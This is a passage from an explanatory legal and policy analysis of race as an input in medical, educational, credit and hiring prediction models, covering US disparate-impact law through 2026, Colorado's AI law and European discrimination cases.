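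Those payments make the legal question clearer than the clinical one. A government that assumes Black veterans have lower normal lung function, and pays them less for the same reading, is classifying by race. It would have to justify that classification under strict scrutiny, even though its equations predict no better than race-neutral ones. The profession abandoned the old tables without a court ruling requiring it to.

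### Race norms in the football concussion settlement

The National Football League's settlement with retired players over head injuries took effect in 2017 and pays players who develop dementia, among other conditions. To show dementia, a player must score far enough below the score expected of a healthy man like him on a set of cognitive tests. Doctors could adjust the expected score for race as well as for age and education. Black adults had scored lower on average in the samples used to set expected scores, so with the race adjustment, a Black player had to do worse than a white player to prove the same decline.

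Suppose the expected score is 40 for white men and 36 for Black men, the standard deviation is 6 points, and a player qualifies if he scores more than 1.5 standard deviations, or 9 points, below the expected score for his race. A white player then qualifies with a score under 31 and a Black player with a score under 27, so if both score 30, only the white player is paid.

Neuropsychologists had developed such norms to avoid diagnosing brain damage in healthy Black patients whose low scores might reflect poorer schooling. Race-norming in the federal aptitude test used the same arithmetic, which raised Black candidates' percentiles and got them referred to employers. The adjustment also raised Black men's percentiles in the settlement, but there a higher percentile meant that a man was healthy, so he did not receive the award.

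Two retired players, Kevin Henry and Najeh Davenport, sued the league in 2020 under the same statute on racial discrimination in contracts that Shirley Ferrill had used against the telemarketer. The league said doctors were free to leave race out, but it had appealed Davenport's award because his doctor had done so. Judge Anita Brody dismissed the suit in March 2021 as an improper attack on a settlement she had already approved, and sent the parties to mediation. The league agreed that June to stop using the norms, and in March 2022 Brody approved a revised settlement that also let players have earlier tests rescored. In August 2022, the Associated Press reported that 61 of the first 646 men rescored had newly qualified for dementia awards. No court decided whether the norms were discriminatory.

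### When a race input improves a medical decision

More and more branches of medicine, and many institutions, are abandoning tools that take race into account, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Some researchers think the movement has gone too far. They accept the criticism of particular formulas but argue that removing race from a model that predicts disease can harm the people the change is meant to protect.

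Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani made the general case for using race in medical predictions in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2023. Suppose a treatment is worth having when the chance of illness exceeds some level t. Among patients with the same record x, a doctor who ignores race compares P(ill | x) with t and treats all of them or none. A doctor who knows race compares P(ill | x, race) with t and can choose separately for each group. The second doctor can always make the same choice as the first, and chooses differently only when a group gains. No racial group is therefore worse off on average, and some are better off.

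The proof assumes accurate probabilities, but biased records can make them inaccurate. It also assumes enough treatment for everyone who would benefit. There are far too few donor kidneys for that, so moving one patient up the waiting list moves another down.

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson showed in 2024 that adding race to a model can compensate for poor data. They studied colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from a long-running study in the American South. Family history is a main risk factor for the disease, but it predicted cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones, probably because their relatives' diagnoses were less reliably recorded. A race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the predictions and raised the share of Black participants in the high-risk group, which would get priority for screening.

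That is good evidence that deleting race can hide risk. Race is compensating here for incomplete family histories, so a hospital with better histories would need a smaller correction. Collecting better histories would also avoid the legal problem, but it would take years and would not help a patient who needs a decision now.

In a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Coots, Goel and colleagues examined how often the difference in risk changes what a doctor does. They took standard risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer that include race, averaged race out of them, and applied both versions to data from national health surveys and a lung cancer screening trial. The race-blind versions substantially misestimated risk for some groups, but at least 95 percent of people got the same recommendation from both versions.

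The other 5 percent lost little, because their risk was close to the point where screening is barely worthwhile. Suppose doctors recommend a scan when the risk is above 1.5 percent, and a race-blind model puts 1,000 patients at 1.4 percent when their true risk is 1.7 percent. Scanning them would find 17 cancers. But the cutoff implies that finding 15 would only just justify the cost and worry of scanning 1,000 people, so the net loss from skipping the scans is equivalent to missing 2 cancers.

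Coots and colleagues assumed that the models with race were accurate, which favors using race, and still found only a small benefit. They expected a larger benefit where doctors have to ration care. The kidney transplant list is such a case. Two men with kidney function scores of 20.8 and 19.1 are almost equally sick, but only the second is building up priority for a transplant. A four-point gap kept Welch from more than six years of priority. The same race input may therefore hardly matter in a screening tool but determine a patient's place on a waiting list.

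### The federal rule on patient care tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, among other attributes, in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies it to "patient care decision support tools," which include paper flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Section 92.210 of the regulation (published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations) forbids a hospital to discriminate through such a tool. It also requires the hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify which of its tools use inputs that measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

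Unlike Regulation B, this regulation does not ban race as an input. A hospital could keep a cancer model that uses race if it had looked into the effects and could defend them. The old kidney factor would be much harder to defend because the profession has withdrawn it. The regulation leaves the cases in between to the hospital's judgment of what is reasonable.

The rule was still in force in 2026, though the law around it had changed. In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the 2024 regulation's gender identity provisions. HHS, the federal health department, announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections against racial discrimination. In July, HHS (2026) ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit care providers for older people, describes that change as limited to Title VI. However, the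 section 1557 regulation requires recipients of federal money to follow the specific prohibitions in the Title VI regulations, so narrowing those prohibitions may well narrow the section 1557 regulation too. These changes don't protect a tool that uses race as an input, because HHS still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination.

The July rule also removed two other provisions. One had required recipients to take affirmative action to overcome the effects of their own past discrimination, and the other had let them give special consideration to race in reaching groups they served poorly. A hospital designing something like the kidney credit could no longer cite either provision.

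Critics on the right also object to race in transplant policy. According to Fox News' *RFK Jr. calls for reforms to organ donation system practices*, the conservative law group America First Legal argues that the equity provisions of a Medicare program to increase kidney transplants violated Title VI, section 1557 and equal protection. The Medicare agency revised the program in June 2026. The agency wrote, according to the conservative outlet The Federalist (2026), that it wanted to "reiterate" that hospitals should allocate organs on medical criteria and never on race. The lawsuits over the kidney factor rest on the same principle, but their plaintiffs are Black patients.

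### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which scored middle school students on their chance of graduating from high school on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it used more than 40 facts about each student in grades six to nine, including test scores, attendance, discipline, family income and race. Teachers and principals received the scores, but the state gave no instructions on how to act on them and did not systematically record what staff did.

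In 2023, The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, found that the system was wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicted that a student would not graduate on time. An internal state review in 2021 had found that the false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students.

The race input may not explain that gap. Suppose a model sorts students into a risky group, where 60 percent do not graduate on time, and a safe group, where 20 percent do not, and these rates are the same for both races. If 500 of 1,000 Black students are in the risky group, 200 of the 600 who graduate on time were wrongly labeled risky, or 33 percent. If only 100 of 1,000 white students are in it, the figure is 40 of 760, or about 5 percent. The model is equally accurate for both races, but a Black student who will graduate on time is more than six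 times as likely to be labeled risky as a white student who will. Removing race would help only to the extent that the race input had wrongly put students in the risky group, and other inputs, such as income, would still produce much of the gap.

The label's effect on the student matters more. A false alarm costs the school some money if the label brings tutoring, but the label can harm the student if it lowers a teacher's expectations. The state did not collect the information needed to tell which happened.

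In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton, Hardt and Abebe used nearly ten years of data to study whether the scores helped. To isolate the effect of the high-risk label, they compared otherwise similar students whose scores fell just above or just below the cutoff. The label may have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect. The system did rank students accurately by risk.

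They also found that the state hardly needed individual scores to decide where help should go. Students at the same school face similar odds, and the large differences are between schools and districts. Choosing schools by their own characteristics would reach at-risk students about as efficiently as choosing individual students.

This finding weakens any legal defense of the race column. Wisconsin's education department is a state agency, so the Equal Protection Clause and Title VI apply to it. The department could argue that the scores only directed help to students, but after the Harvard decision a court would probably ask which students that help was directed away from and whether a race-neutral method would have worked. Perdomo and colleagues describe one such method. No one appears to have challenged the system in court before it ended.

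### University risk scores

Universities have bought similar software that predicts for advisers which students may fail or leave. The Markup reported in 2021 on documents from seven universities that used a product from the education company EAB, at least four of which included race as a predictor. At the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the software labeled Black women high risk at 2.8 times the rate of white women, and Black men at 3.9 times the rate of white men. Advisers could see the label when they met with a student to discuss, for instance, whether to stay in a demanding major.

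Texas A&M University dropped race from its model soon after the report appeared. Disclosure was enough to cause the change, as it largely was with the football league, and no court appears to have ruled on the university scores either. A student who wanted to sue would first have to learn that the score existed. If sued, a public university would be in much the same position as Wisconsin, and a private one that takes federal money would face the same standard under Title VI. The Education Department ended disparate-impact liability under its own Title VI regulations in July 2026, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), so a university that removes race now faces less legal risk from the racial gap that remains in its scores.

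A university that dropped race from its model would probably lose little accuracy. In 2021, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec used several years of records from a large American research university to predict which students would leave after a year. They made the predictions with and without four attributes: gender, underrepresented minority status, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. Including all four made no difference to overall accuracy and made the predictions only marginally fairer. They took this as a mild reason to include the attributes, but a university's lawyer would take it as a reason to leave them out.

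Race adds even less to a prediction once a course is under way. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) describes a model that used early assignments and online activity to predict final grades with about 94 percent accuracy by the sixth week. A student's background is most useful before the first assignment is due, when an adviser knows almost nothing else about the student and a wrong label is hardest to correct.

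## Laws that require attention to racial gaps, and the claim that they compel discrimination

Justice Scalia joined the majority in Ricci, the case about New Haven's discarded promotion exam, but wrote separately about a question the Court had left open. He argued that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions place "a racial thumb on the scales" because they often lead employers to study the racial outcomes of their policies and then decide "based on (because of) those racial outcomes." He thought such decisions were discriminatory and that a law requiring them might violate the Constitution. He predicted a war between disparate impact and equal protection. The federal government adopted his position in 2025, and by late 2026 it had applied his argument to jobs, loans, federal grants and a state law on AI.

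### The argument step by step

1. An employer that decides because of race discriminates, even if it means well.
2. An employer that changes a hiring model because of the racial results decides because of race, even if the new model never receives anyone's race.
3. A law that penalizes unequal results gives employers a reason to make such changes.
4. The government may not push private firms into discrimination that the Constitution forbids the government itself.

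Lawyers support the last step with cases from the civil rights era. In 1964 a Mississippi lunch counter refused to serve a white teacher because she had come in with Black students. In her case, the Supreme Court wrote that a state may not "compel or encourage" racial discrimination by others. Today's dispute is mostly over whether changing a model counts as deciding because of race, and how strongly the law pressures employers to make such changes.

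Scalia's "because of" echoes the test from Feeney, the veterans' preference case. An employer that retrains a model to advance more Black applicants acts because of the effect on a group. Kim would answer that considering race when choosing one rule for everyone differs from sorting people by race.

The law puts more pressure on employers to close a racial gap when the gap is harder to defend. Suppose a company's model selects Black applicants at 70 percent of the white rate. A study showing that the scores predict job performance would cost $200,000, and a lawsuit would cost more. Adjusting the model until the ratio passes 80 percent would cost almost nothing. A company that cares only about money would adjust the model, even if it believed the original scores were sound.

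Critics add that almost any job requirement could expose an employer in this way. The law professor Gail Heriot once promised $10,000 to the favorite charity of anyone who could name a job qualification that had mattered in a real case and affected every protected group equally. That she had not had to pay suggests that group differences are widespread, but a plaintiff must show that the difference is substantial and that a specific practice caused it.

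Scalia suggested that courts could save the statute by treating a racial gap as evidence that helps "smoke out" hidden intent. He doubted that the existing provisions fit this description, because they offered no defense to employers who acted in good faith.

### Executive Order 14281 and the Title VI rule

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, states that disparate-impact liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their results by it. The president told agencies to eliminate such liability wherever the law allowed, give its enforcement low priority, and reconsider pending cases and consent decrees that relied on it. He also told them to explore whether federal law overrides state laws that impose similar liability. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the order's effect depended on how agencies carried it out.

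In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed the disparate-impact part of its Title VI regulations, reasoning that the text of Title VI forbids intentional discrimination and does not mention unintended effects. The repeal matters more than a change of enforcement priorities would, because only agencies could enforce that part of the regulations. If a police department with Justice Department grants now uses a race-blind model that sends far more patrols to Black neighborhoods, nobody can challenge the gap itself under the department's rules, and a resident would have to prove intent.

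### Louisiana v. Callais

The Supreme Court strengthened the argument in April 2026 in a case about voting districts. Louisiana has six seats in Congress, and about a third of its residents are Black. The state had drawn a map with one majority-Black district. Lower courts concluded that the map probably diluted Black votes in violation of section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, and the state added a second such district. A group of non-Black voters then challenged the new map.

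Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act is more similar to disparate-impact law than it may look. In 1980, four Justices read it to cover only voting rules with a discriminatory purpose. Congress responded in 1982 by amending it so that voters could win by proving discriminatory results. In Callais, the Court held that the section imposes liability only when the circumstances give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Challengers must also offer an alternative map that serves all of the state's legitimate goals just as well. Because section 2 did not require a second majority-Black district in Louisiana, complying with it could not justify using race to draw one. Justice Kagan, dissenting for three Justices, wrote that the majority had turned an effects test into a purpose test.

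Five weeks later the Court applied Callais to another districting dispute, Allen v. Milligan, in an unsigned order that referred to "our colorblind Constitution." According to *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World* (Banks, Charles and colleagues, 2026), a majority of the Court had never before used the phrase with approval.

### The June 2026 opinions on jobs and credit

On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were unconstitutional as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission applied them. The commission's chair had requested the opinion. The office rejected the commission's guidelines but upheld the statute by reading it much more narrowly, as the Court had just done with section 2. It interpreted disparate impact as a way of detecting probable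 intent to discriminate, which led to three limits.

- **The employer's defense is easy.** The practice need only be a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job related.
- **The plaintiff must prove the cause.** A complaint has to identify a specific practice and give facts showing that this practice, rather than something outside the firm, produced the gap.
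- **An alternative must be equally good.** The plaintiff has to prove that another practice would narrow the gap and work just as well, cost included. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the plaintiff loses.

These limits would protect nearly every hiring model. A model that predicts performance somewhat better than chance is a reasonable way to pick employees, so its owner would pass the first test. A plaintiff who proposed a fairer model would lose if it were even slightly less accurate, or if experts disagreed about whether it was less accurate.

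The office also objected to the paperwork required by guidelines from 1978. Under them, an employer must validate any selection procedure that has an adverse impact, with as many as 34 essential items of documentation. An employer often cannot know whether it needs such a study until it compares its results by race, so the office concluded that the rule brings race into the evaluation of almost every employment practice. This objection goes further than Ricci, where the Court faulted the city for discarding its test results but did not object to comparing them by race.

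A second opinion, dated June 12, concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. The CFPB had already put the same conclusion into Regulation B, which now states that the Act "does not authorize disparate impact claims," as American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* reports.

The textual case against disparate-impact liability is stronger for credit than for jobs. Title VII forbids employers to classify employees in ways that "otherwise adversely affect" them, and the Fair Housing Act forbids anyone to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Supreme Court has read both phrases as referring to consequences. The credit statute has no such phrase and only forbids lenders to discriminate against an applicant on the basis of race. But congressional reports from the 1970s approved of Griggs, and regulators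 cited that history for decades.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, followed on August 7, according to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*. It voted 2 to 0 to give up disparate-impact claims in every context and to relax obligations from three earlier settlements, all linked to car dealers. It kept its power to sue lenders for intentional discrimination.

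### Colorado's first AI law and the suit against it

The conflict over models themselves came to court in Colorado, which in 2024 became the first state to pass a comprehensive law on AI systems. The law covered systems that were a substantial factor in important decisions such as hiring, lending and school admission. It defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment *or impact* that results from using an AI system and disfavors people because of race, sex, age or another protected characteristic. Companies had to use reasonable care to protect consumers from foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Companies that used the covered systems also had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact every year.

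The definition excluded a company's testing of its own system for bias. It also excluded using a system solely to widen the company's pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI Act on April 9, 2026 (*xAI v. Weiser*), arguing mainly that the law was too vague and violated the First Amendment by requiring outputs to match the state's preferred views. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case with two equal protection claims. It argued that the law forced companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and that it exempted discrimination aimed at diversity. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, describe this as the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law.

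The claim about impact applies Scalia's argument to software. Its weak point is the word "unlawful" in Colorado's definition. If the definition covered only effects that other statutes already prohibited, the law added a duty of care but no new pressure to balance results. Colorado could also say that a company might satisfy the duty without changing any outputs, for instance by checking the accuracy of its training data. The department could answer that a company facing penalties will change the outputs anyway, since that is the easiest way to remove the evidence of impact.

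The claim about diversity is harder to assess because it depends on what the exemption allowed. If it covered only outreach, it allowed the kind of broad recruiting that federal courts have long accepted from employers. If it let a company use a model that rejected white applicants in order to diversify its customers, the state had excused one kind of racial discrimination while penalizing others, and a court would very probably apply strict scrutiny.

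No court has ruled on either claim. On April 27, a magistrate judge approved the parties' agreement to pause enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). Colorado cannot penalize a company for anything it does up to two weeks after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law.

### The replacement law

Colorado repealed the law on May 14, 2026, before it took effect, and replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions in seven areas, including jobs, housing and loans.

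| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No, but existing state discrimination law applies |
| Risk program and impact assessment | Required | Dropped |
| Notice to the consumer | Before the decision, with an explanation afterward | Before the decision, with an explanation after a bad outcome |
| Review by a person after a bad outcome | Limited | On request, where commercially reasonable |
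| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The repeal removed the provisions that the Justice Department had attacked. The National Law Review describes many of xAI's claims as moot, but the case was still open on June 1, when Gibson (2026) summarized it in *xAI v. Weiser*. The agreed pause also covers the replacement law, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), and xAI has 28 days after the attorney general issues formal rules to file its motion. The attorney general filed draft rules on August 11 and is accepting comments until October 26, with final rules due before the new year (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Any ruling on the constitutional question may therefore have to come from a challenge to the replacement law, which is weaker and hardly raises that question.

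In a policy statement proposed on July 1, the FTC argued that even the weaker law raises many of the same concerns and that section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices, may override it. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains the FTC's theory that the risk of liability pressures developers to alter their models' outputs, and that altering them may itself violate section 5. Under this theory, a company that tells customers its model is accurate, then quietly changes the scores to close a gap, would be deceiving them.

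The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects the premise that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal, saying it came from partisan priorities rather than findings about AI. Whether correcting bias reduces accuracy depends on the case. A better measure of need made the hospital tool both fairer and more accurate, while equal approval rates cut the profit of Hardt's lender.

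### What the Justice Department asked of Meta in 2022

Four years before it sued over Colorado's law, the Justice Department required a company to do what it now calls compelled discrimination. In June 2022 it settled a Fair Housing Act case against Meta, Facebook's owner, over housing ads. Advertisers chose an audience, but Meta's software decided which members of that audience saw the ad, and the department alleged that it did so partly by race and sex. Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available, to retire a tool that found people resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to build a system to narrow the race and sex gaps in who saw the ads.

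Meta's system compares the people eligible to see a housing ad with those who have seen it. Since Meta does not ask for race, it estimates the racial makeup of each group from surnames and neighborhoods. If an estimated 40 percent of the eligible audience is Black, but only 25 percent of those who have seen the ad are, the software changes how it bids for ad space until the gap shrinks. The agreement required Meta to reduce the difference in estimated race to 10 percent or less for 81 percent of covered housing ads by the end of 2023. It was set to end on June 27, 2026, about two weeks after the opinion on credit.

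On the department's present reasoning, this remedy looks like racial balancing that the government insisted on. The FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* (the August statement) calls the method of estimating race "sordid" and notes criticism of its high error rates for racial minorities. The department's reversal is not quite complete, though, because it had accused Meta of intentional discrimination as well as disparate impact, and the Supreme Court still allows racial remedies for specific violations. But the target for Meta was a ratio among the people who saw each ad, and Meta could have stopped using race and sex in delivery and still missed it.

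### Replies to the argument

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions do not bind courts, which need give them no more weight than their reasoning merits. Griggs remains law, and a rejected applicant can still sue an employer under Title VII without the government's help. Banks and colleagues point to Mobley v. Workday, in which a job seeker is suing a company whose software screens applicants for many employers.

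Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so it is hard to treat the doctrine as a mistake by judges. The 1991 law fits poorly with the office's narrow reading. Congress passed it to undo much of Wards Cove, a 1989 decision that had made disparate impact claims easier for employers to defend against, and it provided that courts should judge alternative practices by the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision. Yet the office cites Wards Cove for its rule that an alternative must be equally effective, cost included. The office can fairly reply that the rule predates Wards Cove, which quoted it from a 1988 opinion, but only four Justices joined that part of the 1988 opinion.

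Griggs is another difficulty, because the Supreme Court ruled for the Black employees even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The office answers that the finding was doubtful, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The history supports that doubt, but the Court said that a lack of discriminatory intent would not make the tests lawful.

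Both sides rely on Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015). A Dallas nonprofit argued that Texas gave too many low-income housing tax credits to Black inner-city areas and too few to white suburbs. The Supreme Court held, 5 to 4, that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. Justice Kennedy warned that liability based on a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions, and he required strong proof of causation and room for defendants to explain their policies. The Office of Legal Counsel bases its three limits largely on those warnings.

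Kennedy, by contrast, thought the safeguards made disparate-impact law constitutional, and he wrote that "mere awareness of race" does not doom a housing authority's race-neutral efforts. The safeguards also worked when the case returned to the trial court, where the nonprofit lost because it had not shown that a specific policy caused the gap. Employers and landlords who can win on those terms have much less reason to adopt quotas than Scalia feared.

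Defenders of disparate impact add that Callais was about drawing districts, where a state sorts voters by race to reach a racial total, while an employer that drops a useless height requirement doesn't sort anyone by race. Callais also left Title VII and the Fair Housing Act untouched. This reply is correct about the holding, but it is less reassuring than it was in April 2026, because the federal court in the Houston contracting case has already applied Callais outside voting.

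Banks and colleagues take the reply seriously but still expect the reasoning to extend to other laws. They argue that Section 2 was perhaps Congress's clearest instruction to pay attention to racial effects, so if it could not justify a race-conscious response, the vaguer provisions on jobs and housing may do no better. The Court might strike those provisions down or, as in Callais, reinterpret them to require intent. They think the Court should do neither, because the Equal Protection Clause need not stop anyone from finding and remedying racial inequality. The legal scholar Richard Primus concluded in 2003 that equal protection does not forbid disparate-impact statutes. The Office of Legal Counsel quotes his description of the doctrine as an "evidentiary device" but not that conclusion.

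They also identify an odd result for models. A race-blind model can reproduce racial gaps through proxies, and neither of the Supreme Court's constitutional tests applies because nobody has considered race. The colorblind reading puts at risk only the person who notices the gap and tries to reduce it, because only that person has considered race.

### An employer that retrains its screening model

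Suppose the employer whose hiring model falls below the 80 percent threshold gives the records of Black employees more weight and retrains the model. The new version does not take race as an input. The legal outcome depends partly on whether the new version is as accurate as the old one.

| | Old model | Retrained, equally accurate | Retrained, less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants advanced, of 100 | 50 | 46 | 46 |
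| Black applicants advanced, of 100 | 35 | 39 | 39 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 70% | 85% | 85% |
| Advanced applicants who would do the job well, of 85 | 60 | 60 | 55 |

If the alternative model is less accurate, the old model was lawful under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, because it predicted performance and did so better than the alternative. The employer therefore faced no liability that could excuse considering race. The office holds that a neutral change made in order to alter the racial balance is intentional discrimination against those whom it "balanced down," here the white applicants who lost places. Banks and colleagues agree that a court following Ricci could reach that conclusion, both about this change and about reweighting the data.

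Kim's side would answer that the employer was redesigning its test in advance, which Ricci allows. An employer may also accept a less accurate model for other reasons, such as cost. That answer is good if the employer reweighted the data because it had too few records of Black employees to predict their performance well. It is weaker if the employer kept raising the weights until the ratio passed 80 percent, because its purpose was then to reach that ratio.

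The case of an equally accurate model creates a problem for the office's own position. Under its third limit, an employer that refuses an equally good alternative with a smaller racial gap gives grounds for inferring intentional discrimination. But an employer that adopts the alternative because the gap is smaller makes a neutral change in order to alter the racial balance. Like New Haven, it is at risk whichever model it uses. The office could reply that an employer facing a real prospect of liability is correcting probable discrimination, which is a legitimate reason. The office would then be accepting that an employer may sometimes choose between models by their racial results, and would disagree with Kim about how often.

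Even a sympathetic court would have to decide which gap counts. Banks and colleagues note that a model can equalize selection rates, error rates, or the meaning of a given score across groups, but typically not all three at once. During the civil rights era, removing an arbitrary barrier often made hiring both fairer and more accurate. An accurate model, however, can widen gaps because it learns from inequalities that do predict the outcome, and disparate-impact law gives employers little guidance on how to weigh accuracy against narrower gaps.

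An employer could try to avoid the problem by never measuring its model's racial results. That choice leaves no record of a racial motive, and it has become less risky now that the agencies no longer bring disparate-impact cases. But a rejected applicant can still bring a private suit and compel the company to hand over its data, which will contain the gap whether or not the employer measured it.

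## The same model under European and British law

The lender's use of a race column would be unlawful in Europe too. The main rule there bans direct discrimination, which means treating one person less favorably than another because of a protected attribute, with or without intent to discriminate. A defendant can justify indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, by showing a legitimate aim and proportionate means, but direct race discrimination has no such general defense. A European Union directive of 2000 bans both kinds of discrimination by race or ethnic origin in jobs, education, housing and services, including loans. Britain has left the Union but has similar bans in its Equality Act 2010.

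### A good motive: the JFS school case

JFS, a Jewish school in London with far more applicants than places, gave priority to children whom the Office of the Chief Rabbi recognized as Jewish. Recognition depended on whether the child's mother was Jewish by descent or by Orthodox conversion. The school refused a 13-year-old boy whose family practiced Judaism because his Italian mother had converted in a non-Orthodox synagogue. His father sued.

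In *R (on the application of E) v Governing Body of JFS* (2009), the UK Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 for the family. The school said it was only following religious law. Lord Phillips, the court's president, answered that the grounds of a decision are the factual criteria the decision-maker applied, whatever the reason for choosing them. The school had applied a test of descent from the Jewish people, which is a test of ethnic origin. The four dissenters thought the ground was religious. According to the court's press summary, the majority also held that people can discriminate directly without realizing it.

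Lord Phillips relied on an earlier case about a swimming pool in Eastleigh. The council let people swim free once they reached pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. A man of 61 had to pay 75 pence while his wife swam free. The council lost, even though its rule did not mention sex and it wanted to help people whose incomes had probably fallen.

He suggested that this strictness may be a defect in English law. A preference that meets a minority's special needs usually involves no ill will, yet it counts as discrimination against everyone outside the group, and the law allows no justification. A bank that lowers Black applicants' risk scores in good faith would be in this position. He added that a court needs to examine the decision-maker's state of mind only when the criterion is unclear, as when a shopkeeper tells a fat black man that he does not serve "people like you." If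 a model has a race column, the court can find the criterion in the formula and does not need to make that inquiry.

JFS replaced its descent test with one based on religious practice, such as synagogue attendance. Lord Phillips expected the new test to favor much the same children, but only indirectly. Similarly, a lender that deletes its race column but keeps inputs correlated with race can try to justify the racial gap that remains.

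### Accurate statistics: the Test-Achats case

A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge men and women the same prices, but it let member states permit different prices where sex was a determining risk factor and accurate statistics supported the difference. Belgium permitted different prices for life insurance. The consumer group Test-Achats and two men challenged the Belgian law. Insurers had charged the men more than women of the same age, according to *Injustice by generalization*, a commentary on the case.

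As advocate general, an officer who proposes a ruling to the judges, Kokott (2010) advised the EU's highest court in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others* to strike the exemption down. She compared sex with race, arguing that people choose neither and that no one would accept health insurance priced by skin color, even though the risk of skin cancer varies with it. She added that work, diet and other habits also strongly affect how long a person lives, and that insurers used sex as a substitute for these facts partly because it was easier to record. She noted that the US Supreme Court had reached the same conclusion in *Manhart* more than thirty years earlier.

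The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres* (2011), reached the same result as Kokott on narrower grounds. The directive treated men and women as comparable for insurance purposes, so an exemption with no end date defeated the directive's aim. The court declared the exemption invalid from December 21, 2012. It did not adopt Kokott's broader view that statistics alone cannot justify direct discrimination. The question hardly arises for race, because the 2000 directive never contained an exemption for statistics.

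In its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), the European Commission said that an insurer could still record customers' sex to estimate the insurer's total costs, and could still aim advertising at men or women. If men cost an insurer €300 a year on average and women €200, the single price that covers its costs is €250 with equal numbers of each. If its advertising raises the share of women to 70 percent, that price falls to €230. Insurers could also use factors correlated with sex, provided these were true risk factors in their own right.

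The Commission thought the ruling did not affect employer-provided pensions, for which a separate directive allows different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justify them. On that reading, an employer in Europe could offer the kind of unequal annuities that Arizona had to give up in Norris.

### The lender's race column compared

A British or EU court would very probably find the bank's use of race as an input to be direct discrimination, because it leads the bank to approve Black applicants and refuse white applicants with the same finances. Neither the bank's good purpose nor the accuracy of its predictions would be a defence. An American court would reach the same result under Regulation B.

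The systems differ more over a race-blind model. If the bank deletes the race column and still refuses Black applicants more often, those applicants can sue in Britain or the EU for indirect discrimination, and the bank must justify its formula. In the United States, Regulation B no longer supports such a claim, though the Fair Housing Act still does for home loans. An American state can also try to justify a racial classification under strict scrutiny, while a British public body needs a specific exception in the statute.

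### A Finnish credit score

In July 2015 the lender Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was trying to buy building materials online, although he had no record of missed payments. It had bought his credit score from another company. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* explains that the score awarded points for sex, age, first language and place of residence, according to how common bad credit records were in each group. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers got fewer than Swedish speakers. Neither company asked about his income. He would have received the credit had he been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

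Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on March 21, 2018, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*. According to Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring*, the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once and set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the lender continued. The lender had defended the practice by citing economic reasons. It did not appeal.

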